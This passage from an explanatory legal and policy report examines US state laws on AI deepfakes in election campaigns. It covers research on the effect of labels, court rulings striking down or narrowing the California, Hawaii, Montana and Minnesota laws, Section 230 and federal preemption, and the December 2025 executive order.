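Experiments suggest that voters may believe politicians who dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, as Ilana Beller of Public Citizen fears. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* found that people often mistook a real video for a deepfake if it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely told people that the real confession was a deepfake, the average rating of Carter's guilt was 1.29, compared with 2.18 among people who got no warning. In a later experiment with a vegan influencer who confessed to eating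 meat, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance.

General warnings have a similar drawback. Telling people that deepfakes exist lowered Carter's guilt rating to 1.49 when the confession was real. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

### Which rules does the evidence favor?

If a state requires labels, the experiments support wording that tells viewers what is false. Utah's "This video content generated by AI" resembles the label that had the least effect in Wittenberg's first experiment. A label saying that the content "did not actually occur", one of the options before Oklahoma's Ethics Commission, looks more useful, ideally with a mention of AI. None of these experiments tested that combination in a campaign ad.

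Labels also need to be large enough to notice. California's AB 502 sets a minimum size for labels on video and Utah's law doesn't, so AB 502 is more promising in this respect. But the AAPC's results suggest that a more visible label also harms an honest ad more. This is a reason to require prominent labels only on content that would mislead people, as California's AB 2355 tries to do, and not on every ad with an AI-drawn background.

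Narrow rules have a drawback too, according to Wittenberg and colleagues. When only some AI content is labeled, people may assume the rest is authentic, though the evidence for this is mixed. Brennen's participants preferred either a label on all AI ads or a ban on deceptive ones to rules that covered only deceptive uses, but their preferences don't show which rule would inform them best.

The case for a ban rests on the harm that labels don't prevent. If people who know that a confession is fake still hold it against the candidate, a label can't fully protect her. The evidence that damage fades supports concentrating a ban on the period when people are voting, but it doesn't show whether 30 or 45 days is better. None of these experiments tested how much removing a fake quickly would help.

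It's also unclear whether the laws change what campaigns do. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) used detection software on websites, emails and posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. They checked 505 images on X that the software had flagged as AI-generated, and none had a disclosure. This isn't necessarily worse than the Wesleyan Media Project's finding that 69 percent of AI ads had no disclaimer, because many of the 505 images may not have needed one. Most state laws cover only deceptive content, and the software made mistakes. In a test on 340 images, it wrongly flagged about one in ten of those that weren't AI-generated. It flagged only 6 percent of the candidates' images on X, so many of the flagged images could be false alarms.

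The researchers found no overall link between whether a state had a law and how much AI its candidates used. Federal candidates used slightly less where a law was in force, while state candidates showed no clear difference. If the laws were changing behavior, the drop would more likely appear among state candidates, because states have much firmer authority over their own elections than over races for Congress.

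## Which of these rules does the First Amendment allow?

Federal judges have ruled against election deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana on free-speech grounds, and no court is known to have upheld one against the same objection. Minnesota's ban remains in force, but the appeals court that left it in place didn't decide whether it is constitutional. States can still punish fraud, defamation and lies about how to vote. The law is less settled on how far they can go in requiring labels.

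### Which political lies can a state punish?

The First Amendment gives political speech its strongest protection, and that protection covers many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming to have received military medals. Four justices rejected the idea that false speech is generally unprotected, and two more agreed that this law restricted too much speech.

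The government can punish lies that cause certain kinds of harm. Fraud usually requires that someone relied on the lie and lost something as a result. Defamation requires a false factual claim that damages a person's reputation. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials who sue for defamation must also prove actual malice, which means that the speaker knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. California's 2019 law has the same requirement.

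A candidate could probably sue a campaign for defamation if it made a realistic fake video of her confessing to bribery, because the campaign would know she never confessed. James Talarico would have a much weaker case over the Republican video in which his AI double recited posts he had really written. Obvious parody has even stronger protection. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude fake ad about the preacher Jerry Falwell because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact.

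If a law restricts speech because of its subject or message and goes beyond these categories, courts normally apply strict scrutiny. The state must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, a test that few laws pass.

Courts apply a lighter test, called exacting scrutiny, to disclosure rules for campaign money. It requires a substantial relation between the rule and an important government interest. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed corporations to spend on elections but upheld rules requiring ads to name their sponsors. An AI label, however, describes an ad's content, not who paid for it, so courts may not apply the lighter test. Disclosure rules can also fail that test. In 2019 a federal appeals court stopped Maryland from requiring a group of newspapers to publish details of the political ads on their websites.

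### The Harris parody

The leading deepfake case began on July 26, 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris, then the vice president and a candidate for president. An AI clone of her voice narrates the ad. The fake Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire", according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the legal group that represents Kohls. He labeled the video as parody on YouTube. Elon Musk then shared it on X without mentioning that it was a parody or that AI had made it.

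Gov. Gavin Newsom denounced the video and endorsed laws against such content. On September 17, he signed AB 2839, California's 120-day ban on deceptive election content, and Kohls sued within minutes. Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked the law on October 2, and the state didn't appeal that order. The satirical website the Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humor, later joined the case.

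Mendez issued his final ruling on August 29, 2025. He explained his reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025).

### Why AB 2839 failed

Both sides agreed that the law had to pass at least strict scrutiny. Mendez found that it discriminated by content, because it covered only certain election topics, and by speaker, because it set looser rules for broadcasters, websites and candidates who made fakes of themselves. He also found that it discriminated by viewpoint, because it banned fakes likely to harm a candidate but not equally false ones likely to help, such as an invented video of a candidate rescuing a child from a fire.

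California argued that the law resembled the established rules against fraud and defamation. Mendez disagreed because the law required only that harm be "reasonably likely", counted harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects" as well as her reputation, and didn't require anyone to have relied on the fake. An intent to deceive voters couldn't make up for these differences, since *Alvarez* protects even some deliberate lies. He was most troubled that anyone who received the content could sue, because people could use such lawsuits to silence political opponents.

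He did accept that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections. The legislature had cited real examples, including the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire, and an expert had testified that deepfakes can confuse voters and reduce their trust in results.

The law failed on the means. Mendez wrote that people harmed by a fake could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. He also suggested several ways to write a narrower law:

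- Cover only false speech that actually causes interference with voters, coercion or intimidation.
- Cover only provably false statements about matters such as the time, place or manner of voting.
- Let only candidates who have actually been harmed sue.

Mendez also considered counter-speech, which means answering false speech with more speech instead of suppressing it. California's expert said that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for the government to correct. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the corrections that users write on X, and to Grok, the AI chatbot there. Mendez added fact-checking and public education. He ruled that California had to prove such alternatives would fail, not just that a ban was easier, and that it had offered no substantial evidence that they would.

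That conclusion reflects the burden of proof more than it describes how voters behave. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a fact-check repairs the damage from a fake, and a copy of the Harris video spread widely without its label. A state with better evidence, especially about fakes released in the last few days before a vote, might do better on this point.

### The label on parody

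AB 2839 allowed satire only if it carried a label saying that someone had manipulated the media "for purposes of satire or parody". The state asked Judge Mendez to apply the lighter test for campaign disclosures to this requirement. He refused because the label changed a creative work and because the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above him, applies strict scrutiny even to pure transparency rules when they compel noncommercial speech.

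The required size made the problem worse, because the label had to be as large as the largest text in the video and in many cases would have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke".

The state then offered to drop the size requirement and keep the rest. But the label rule on its own would have applied to satire and not to more harmful fakes that weren't meant to be funny. Mendez objected to singling out humor when the state could require labels on materially deceptive content generally. He didn't decide whether a general rule would be constitutional, but it would avoid that objection.

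Mendez also found the law too vague. An AI video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and anger other voters, so it's hard to know in advance whether it will hurt her chances. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position, which Mendez took as evidence that the law's limits were too unclear.

### After the ruling

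Although Mendez found all of AB 2839 unconstitutional, his injunction protected only the three plaintiffs from enforcement by state officials. California filed an appeal on September 19, 2025, but the questions listed in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) all concern AB 2655, the separate law on platforms. There is no sign that the state appealed the AB 2839 ruling, or that the Ninth Circuit had decided the AB 2655 case by early December 2026.

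California instead rewrote AB 2839 as AB 502. It removes several of the flaws Mendez identified, including lawsuits by recipients and the label requirement for recognizable satire. It also fixes the viewpoint problem by treating helpful and harmful fakes alike, which makes AB 502 broader but easier to defend.

AB 502 still faces other objections. It restricts speech because of its content, and it lets candidates label fakes of themselves but denies most other people that option. It also doesn't require proof that a fake harmed anyone. The state would still have to show that defamation suits and counter-speech are not enough. No court is known to have ruled on AB 502 by early December.

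### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's law, Act 191, allowed deepfakes with a label, but Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down on January 30, 2026, three days before it would have taken effect for the election year. The Babylon Bee was again a plaintiff, along with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post AI images of Gov. Josh Green, including one of him holding a sign reading "Satire and parody require labels."

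In the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Park, like Mendez, accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found that the state hadn't used the least restrictive means. She also addressed the recklessness standard in Act 191, which banned distributing a deepfake in "reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing how people vote.

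Act 191's standard sounds like actual malice, but the actual-malice test requires a speaker to consider whether a claim is true. Act 191 would instead have required O'Brien to guess whether her picture might cost Green votes. Park found this standard too vague because officials could apply it according to their own political views.

The law was also very broad. It covered any alteration made with "digital technology", a term it didn't define, and the state's lawyer conceded that it could apply to a private message seen by one person. Many people and groups could sue, including organizations representing voters who were likely to be deceived.

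Park relied heavily on education as an alternative. Even Hawaii's expert agreed that people with better media skills are more likely to recognize deepfakes, though he noted that teaching those skills would cost more than a ban. Park answered that a state can't sacrifice speech for efficiency. Experiments with such lessons have had more mixed results than this exchange suggests, but Hawaii had the burden of proof and hadn't shown that education would work less well than the law.

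Hawaii chose not to appeal and paid more than $118,000 in legal fees, according to *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii* (2025), a page that Alliance Defending Freedom updated after the ruling. The group represented the plaintiffs.

A third ruling came during the 2026 campaign. Montana's 2025 law covered AI content meant to deceive voters in the 60 days before an election, according to KPAX's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). Dan Bartel, a former legislator, and his political committee challenged it after three people or groups complained about the committee's AI mailers. In August the state's campaign regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political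 Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026).

The lawsuit continued anyway, and in September Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). Montana could not stop Bartel or the committee from using AI-generated ads in this election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). The law required disclosures on deepfakes (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). Together with the Hawaii ruling, the decision suggests that a label option may not protect an otherwise broad law.

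### Minnesota

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban, joined by Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabeled copy of the Harris video. Violators face criminal penalties, and state or local candidates who break the law also lose their nomination or office. On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit refused to block the law while the case continued.

The court decided on procedural grounds. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a post on a law blog, reprints the main passages. The court held that Kohls lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because the ban covers only videos that a reasonable person would believe, and he labels his as parody. Franson had standing because her repost had no label, but she had voted for the law and then waited 16 months after it passed to ask for urgent relief.

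The Eighth Circuit's reading makes Minnesota's ban much narrower. NCSL lists Minnesota among the states that prohibit deepfakes even with a label, but the court treated a parody label as enough to take Kohls's video outside the ban. A campaign might therefore try labeling a serious fake "parody". In their request for a rehearing, Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) argued that the statute has no exception for labels and that the word "parody" was in the video's title, not in the video itself.

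Mendez and Park had reached the opposite conclusion, finding that satire sometimes fools people and could therefore fall under laws with a similar "reasonable person" test. This matters because a satirist may lose the right to challenge a ban if the court reads it as excluding satire, but can sue and will probably win if the court reads it as including satire.

The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), which the group has since updated, reports that the Eighth Circuit denied a rehearing and that the trial court was holding the case for possible coordination with a lawsuit by X Corp. X's constitutional claims had been on hold during Kohls's appeal, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). There is no sign of a ruling on the free-speech claims in either case.

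When a court reaches those claims, Minnesota will face an unfavorable precedent. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit struck down another Minnesota law, which banned deliberate lies about ballot measures, partly because opponents could answer the lies. The trial judge has also already thrown out an expert's statement that the state submitted to show that counter-speech is not enough, and that cited an article ChatGPT had invented.

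| Law | Court and date | Result | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2839 | U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, August 2025 | Unconstitutional; since rewritten | Free speech and vagueness |
| Hawaii's Act 191 | U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, January 2026 | Unconstitutional; no appeal | Free speech and vagueness |
| Minnesota's ban | Eighth Circuit, February 2026 | Still enforceable; case continues | Standing and delay |
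| Montana's 2025 law | Federal district court, September 2026 | Not enforceable against the plaintiffs in this election | Free speech |

None of these rulings binds a federal court in Utah or Oklahoma, which are in the Tenth Circuit. Judges there may still find their reasoning persuasive.

### The case for narrow bans

The states' best argument starts with the harm a deepfake does to the person it shows. The Montana Legislature compared deepfakes to forcing someone to speak on video under threat. A candidate can deny a claim made in an ordinary attack ad, but a convincing deepfake makes her appear to confirm the claim herself, which makes her denial harder to believe.

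*Alvarez* also involved a very different lie. Alvarez lied about himself, and the leading opinion suggested that a public database of medal winners could expose such liars. No database can disprove a fake confession released two days before an election. Counter-speech works best when there's time for it, and voters can't change their ballots if the correction comes after they have voted.

A limit on political speech can survive strict scrutiny. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. A deepfake ban for the last few weeks before a vote would likewise restrict speech for a limited time and leave candidates free to make the accusation in a deepfake by other means. But officials could enforce the Tennessee law without deciding whether a statement was true or whether anyone would believe it.

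Supporters can also challenge Mendez's finding of viewpoint discrimination. Defamation law punishes harmful lies but not flattering ones, yet it is widely accepted. This comparison works only if a deepfake law resembles defamation law in other ways, and AB 2839 did not.

Free-speech groups worry mainly about who would decide which messages are allowed. Adam Schulman, a lawyer for Bartel, said the Montana case was about the right to criticize politicians without the government making that choice (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen*). The facts of these cases support him. California's governor denounced a parody of his party's presidential candidate, then signed a law that could have covered it. In Montana, complaints over satirical mailers led to months of legal proceedings before the regulator agreed that the mailers were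 satire.

In *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called Hawaii's law an overly broad response to deepfakes. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Mendez cited, thinks the law should leave lies about campaigns or officials alone, but that a narrow ban on lies about election procedures might raise fewer problems. In 2018, the Supreme Court similarly wrote that it didn't doubt states' power to ban messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

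The supporters' case is strongest for banning a realistic video of a wholly invented confession, released just before a vote. Critics are most persuasive about almost everything else the struck-down laws covered. A court could accept both arguments by allowing a ban on only the first kind of video, but no state has yet persuaded a judge that its law is that narrow.

### A 45-day ban on realistic fakes

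Several features of Sen. Heidi Balderree's outline for Utah would help it in court. Its window is shorter than AB 2839's. It covers only realistic fakes, which excludes cartoonish parody, and the person distributing the fake must act knowingly or recklessly, which excludes many innocent mistakes.

The intent requirement is less helpful than it looks. If the ban covered only fakes meant to injure a candidate, a judge who followed Mendez would call it viewpoint discrimination. Balderree's outline avoids this by also covering fakes meant to influence the election result, but nearly all political speech is meant to do that. Hawaii's law also covered fakes that helped a candidate, but Park expected people to enforce it only against harmful ones.

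The Utah ban, as outlined, would probably fail under the courts' reasoning in the California and Hawaii cases. It doesn't require the depicted event to be false or the fake to do any harm, and it has no exemption for satire that looks real. The possibility of jail time would also deter people from making lawful jokes. Utah already has defamation law, so the state would need evidence that a lawsuit or a public denial wouldn't be enough.

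Balderree could improve the bill's chances of surviving a First Amendment challenge by requiring a false depiction of a material fact, actual malice about that fact, and an intent to deceive voters. Exempting satire without requiring a label would also help. These changes would make the bill resemble defamation law, except that it would have a deadline.

Speed would remain a problem because candidates need a fake taken down before the election, but a court order that stops speech before a full trial is a prior restraint, the kind of restriction that judges distrust most. Criminal penalties don't require such an order, but they may come too late to help the candidate. A state could give these cases priority in court, as California does, but a judge would still have only days to decide questions that usually take months or years to resolve in a defamation trial.

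### A plain disclosure rule

A rule requiring labels on campaign deepfakes is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than any ban on them, because it lets the ad run. It doesn't need to require intent or actual malice, since it doesn't punish the ad's message. Its survival depends more on who must add the label, how much room the label takes, and whether it prevents deception.

California's AB 2355 is the easier kind of rule to defend. It applies only to political committees, which must already name themselves on their ads, and it requires an eight-word label only when AI content would mislead a reasonable person. That condition ties the label to the state's interest in preventing deception and excludes most parody.

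Utah's current law is easier to defend because its label is short and it covers only ads paid for by campaigns, parties or contributions. But it requires the label even on an AI-drawn sunrise or obvious satire. The state would have trouble explaining how a warning on the sunrise protects voters, especially since experiments suggest that AI labels can make people doubt accurate information. Mendez's remark about killing the joke would apply to a campaign's comic ad as well as to Kohls's videos.

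Either law could still face strict scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit's rule on compelled speech seriously threatens AB 2355, even though the label it requires is narrower than AB 2839's label for parody. A court might treat AB 2355's label like a sponsor's name, because it is short, factual and limited to organized campaigns, or it might decide that a label about content needs a stronger justification.

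States would take a bigger risk by extending the duty to fans such as Charles Curran, who made the Batman videos of Spencer Pratt. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A person posting a homemade video has a similar claim to speak without adding government-written words.

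### A ban on fraudulent impersonation

A ban on posing as someone else's campaign has the strongest legal basis of the three. The leading opinion in *Alvarez* gave laws against impersonating government officials as an example of valid limits on lying. Such a ban targets a lie about who is speaking, so officials don't have to judge whether the political message is true. Satirists who post under their own names don't tell that lie, so they have less need for a satire exemption.

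The AI Ads Act would keep the word "fraudulently", which helps it under the First Amendment, but would drop the requirement that the impersonation be "damaging". Fraud usually involves injury, so keeping some form of that requirement would make the ban safer from a legal challenge. The bill would be easiest to defend when applied to a robocall that poses as a senator's campaign and falsely announces that she has quit the race, because voters who believe it may stay home.

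Rep. Mike Collins's fake video of Sen. Jon Ossoff is a harder case. If the FEC treated any realistic imitation of an opponent as fraudulent impersonation, the ban would start to resemble AB 2839 and face many of the same objections. Courts are much more likely to uphold the narrow reading, which would probably leave the video legal.

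## When does federal law override the states' rules?

A state election law can satisfy the First Amendment and still be unenforceable because a federal law overrides it. Lawyers call this preemption, and it follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law. Congress can preempt state laws by stating in a statute that they don't apply, and courts also set aside state laws that conflict with a federal one. For election deepfakes, the federal statutes that matter most cover online platforms, federal campaigns and broadcasting. The Trump administration wants Congress to pass a statute on AI in general.

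### Section 230 and AB 2655

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from most liability for what their users post. It bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it overrides state laws that would treat it that way. If a campaign posts a candidate's fake confession on X, the candidate can sue the campaign for defamation but not X.

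California's AB 2655 would have made platforms with at least a million users in the state remove or label such videos. On August 5, 2025, Judge John Mendez ruled from the bench that Section 230 preempted the whole law. On August 20, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) barred the state from enforcing the law against X and Rumble, the two platforms that had sued.

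X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) quotes his reasoning from the court record. Nobody disputed that X and Rumble are online services or that users supply the deepfakes. The question was whether AB 2655 treated the platforms as publishers, and Mendez found that each of its main duties did:

- **Removal.** Platforms had to take down certain deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. Deciding whether to withdraw someone's work is a publisher's job.
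- **Labeling.** Adding a label changes how a post appears, so it resembles editing.
- **Reporting.** Platforms had to let users report deepfakes and respond within 36 hours. This duty depended on the other two, so it failed with them.

The reporting duty also conflicted with a part of Section 230 that protects services when they give people tools to filter out objectionable material. Congress wanted to encourage such tools, but AB 2655 would have let officials sue a platform whose tool they considered inadequate.

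Mendez accepted the platforms' argument that they could hardly comply because they can't know everything a politician has or hasn't said. The law covered at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections. It also covered "elected officials" without defining the term, which could mean hundreds of thousands of people nationwide. Platforms would have had good reason to remove too much.

X's brief gives an example of how hard platforms' decisions could be. In 2024 the Harris campaign's KamalaHQ account posted a five-second clip of JD Vance conceding that the anti-union label sometimes fits Republicans. The clip ended just before he added, "but not me and not Donald Trump." The words were real, but the cut changed their meaning. A platform would have had three days to decide whether AB 2655 applied to the clip.

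The injunction protected only X and Rumble, but California soon agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any service that Section 230 protects, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement*, 2025). No platform therefore had to comply during the 2026 campaign. Because of this agreement, Mendez didn't decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment.

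### The appeal

The agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment. In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate the law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

According to X Corp., California argues that AB 2655 doesn't treat platforms as publishers because they must act on any reported post that meets the definition, which leaves them no editorial choice. X replies that forcing a publisher's decision still treats the company as a publisher, and that someone at the platform would have to judge whether each post met the definition.

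California also argues that platforms wouldn't have to search for deepfakes, and that any penalty would be for disobeying a statute, not for publishing. X disputes the first point. It responds to the second that anyone could describe any statutory claim as a failure to obey the law, which would leave Section 230 with little effect.

X has the stronger position under existing precedent. In a 2025 case against Twitter, the Ninth Circuit applied Section 230 because the company could have avoided liability only by removing users' posts. AB 2655 requires something close to that. Even if California wins on this point, it must still defend the law against the First Amendment claims. There was no sign of a decision by early December 2026.

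### What states can still ask of platforms

If Mendez's ruling stands, states can't make platforms remove or label their users' deepfakes, but they can still act against the people who make them. People who only share them may have a defense, because Section 230 protects users as well as companies. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court ruled that a woman who had reposted someone else's article online was not liable for defamation. A supporter who shares a campaign's deepfake could make the same argument against a ban on distribution, such as AB 502 or Maryland's law.

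Washington state asks much less of platforms than AB 2655 did. McCoy and Ovtchinnikova (2024) explain in *Synthetic Content, Real Regulations* that an online service is liable there only if it removes the disclaimer from a fake or changes a message to include synthetic media. That rule has a good chance of surviving a challenge under federal law. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit wrote that a website loses its federal protection if its own editing makes a message unlawful, for example by deleting "not" from a statement that someone did not steal an artwork. Removing a required label from a deepfake looks similar.

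Section 230 doesn't protect content that a platform creates itself. Courts haven't settled whether this includes a deepfake that the platform's own AI tool generates at a user's request.

X argued that Section 230 preempted Minnesota's ban too, but in December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that the company lacked standing. The ban requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X hadn't shown that it ever spreads deepfakes with that intent, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. An intent requirement may therefore keep a ban from applying to platforms, which would avoid the conflict with Section 230 but leave them with no duty to take deepfakes down.

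States have had more success with lawsuits over how apps work. A Minnesota judge let the state's case against TikTok proceed because it concerned "how the app's features are designed to facilitate known harm", not particular videos, according to *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Meta must wait until the end of a similar case to appeal its loss on Section 230 (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses*, 2026). Neither case was about elections, and this approach suits deepfakes poorly because people nearly always object to what they show.

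Voluntary rules fill part of the gap. McCoy and Ovtchinnikova found that several major ad platforms already required disclaimers on realistic fakes in political ads. A state can encourage such policies, but under Mendez's reasoning it can't require them.

### Races for Congress and president

FECA, the federal campaign-finance law, has a broad preemption clause. The FEC's regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Effect on State law*, applies it to "any provision of State law with respect to election to Federal office". Read literally, that wording would override every state rule on AI ads about candidates for Congress or president.

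The rest of the regulation lists what federal law controls and what it leaves to the states, and neither list includes AI labels. Federal law controls how campaign committees register, what they disclose about their money, and how much they may raise and spend. States keep control of matters such as voter registration and "voting fraud, theft of ballots, and similar offenses", according to FindLaw's *Effect on State law*.

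Past opinions of the Federal Election Commission (FEC) suggest that states can't require AI labels from federal campaigns, because the FEC has let those campaigns ignore rules that look much like these. The FEC's *Federal and State Campaign Finance Laws* (1995), a guide that is now partly outdated, explains that the Federal Election Campaign Act (FECA) preempts state and local laws requiring campaign ads to disclose information that federal law doesn't require. The commission had decided that federal committees could ignore rules requiring an ad to name the candidate's party, identify the campaign officers responsible for the ad, or warn against littering.

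Bans are harder to classify. A state could plausibly treat a deepfake that gives the wrong election date as an offense similar to voting fraud. The comparison is weaker for a fake confession, which may change how people vote but doesn't interfere with voting itself.

Courts have sometimes read the clause narrowly. In *Karl Rove & Co. v. Thornburgh* (1994), a federal appeals court let a consulting firm use state law to hold a former Senate candidate liable for his campaign's unpaid bills. But unlike debt law, which applies to everyone, deepfake laws are written specifically for elections.

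This uncertainty gives states a reason to leave federal candidates out of their laws, as Louisiana does. Minnesota's law includes federal candidates, but McCoy and Ovtchinnikova thought the state probably couldn't legally apply it to ads about them. California excludes federal campaigns from its AI label rule but not from AB 502.

Exempting federal candidates from a state's rules avoids a legal fight but leaves a gap, because FECA can displace a state rule without replacing it. The federal ban on misrepresenting campaign authority probably doesn't cover videos like Rep. Mike Collins's fake of Sen. Jon Ossoff, and a state label rule might not apply to them either. Joseph Chaplik, an Arizona candidate for Congress, accused a political action committee of breaking the state's AI law, and the committee could argue in court that FECA displaces that law. His defamation claim is safer because defamation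 law isn't specific to elections.

### Why stations are exempt

Under section 315 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 315), a broadcaster that lets one candidate use its airtime must offer the same opportunity to rivals. It has "no power of censorship" over what the candidates broadcast, so it can't reject a candidate's ad for being false. A separate section gives federal candidates a right to reasonable access to commercial stations.

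*Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959) began when a Senate candidate in North Dakota accused a farmers' union on television of plotting to set up a Communist "Soviet" in the state. The union sued the station. The Supreme Court ruled that the station wasn't liable, because federal law had prevented it from cutting the accusation. The union could still sue the candidate.

The same reasoning would stop a state from punishing a station for airing a candidate's deepfake. California's 2019 law and Washington's law exempt stations broadly, while the exemptions in AB 502 and Maryland's law follow the federal rule more closely.

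If Collins had bought time on an Atlanta station for the Ossoff video and appeared at the end to approve it, the station would have had to run it. Putting the station's own warning over the picture might have counted as censorship. The station could have refused the same video from a super PAC, because section 315 protects only candidates' use of the airwaves. A state could therefore hold the station responsible for the super PAC's ad without conflicting with that section.

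The campaign that made the ad must still follow any valid state law. The rule also doesn't apply to social media companies, which can reject a candidate's ad. The state exemptions for news reports are separate and often require a disclaimer if the station suspects that AI made the material, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*.

### The December 2025 order

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against what he considers excessive state regulation of AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 different ones. But a president can't preempt, or override, state laws by executive order. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can do that. The order instead directs federal officials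 to pressure the states and prepare for preemption.

| What the order directs | Can it displace a state law without Congress? |
|---|---|
| A Justice Department task force sues states over their AI laws | Only if a court rules against the law |
| The Commerce Department identifies "onerous" state laws | No, but a law on the list may lead to a lawsuit or lost funding |
| The Commerce Department withholds some broadband money | No, a state can keep its law and lose the money |
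| Agencies consider attaching conditions to other grants | No, but a state may agree not to enforce its law in return for a grant |
| The Federal Communications Commission considers a disclosure standard for AI models | Possibly, if an existing statute gives it the power |
| The Federal Trade Commission explains when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws | No, a policy statement only gives the agency's view |
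| White House advisers draft a law preempting state AI laws | No, Congress must pass it |

The order never mentions elections, campaigns or deepfakes. The only example it names is a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms. The part closest to election rules directs the Commerce Department to identify laws that may force "AI developers or deployers" to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

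The order doesn't define "deployers", so the Justice Department could argue that a campaign becomes one by making an ad with AI. It could then challenge Utah's labeling requirement, which covers even an AI-drawn sunrise. That argument would stretch the order's wording, which was evidently written with AI companies in mind. Private plaintiffs, not the task force, brought the cases that led to the rulings against deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana.

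Election laws have no express protection either. The order lists subjects that the White House's proposed law should leave to the states, including child safety and state governments' own use of AI. Elections aren't on the list, although the administration may add "other topics". The list applies only to the proposed law, not to the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

### The White House letter and HB 286

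The White House soon showed that it could stop a state bill without going to court. HB 286, by Utah Rep. Doug Fiefia, a former Google executive, dealt with AI developers rather than elections. It would have required companies building the most advanced models to publish safety and child-protection plans and report incidents, protected whistleblowers, and capped penalties at $1 million. PYMNTS reported that a House committee approved it unanimously.

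On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo about the bill to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) says the administration is "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill". It cites no law and proposes no changes, and Utah had no legal duty to follow it.

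The House put the bill on hold anyway. In *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, Cabrera (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Schultz understood some of the administration's concerns, particularly about states legislating on national security. Fiefia had argued that the bill wouldn't affect how companies develop AI. ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who have lost children to online harms, complained that the officials opposing the bill had been unwilling to discuss its merits.

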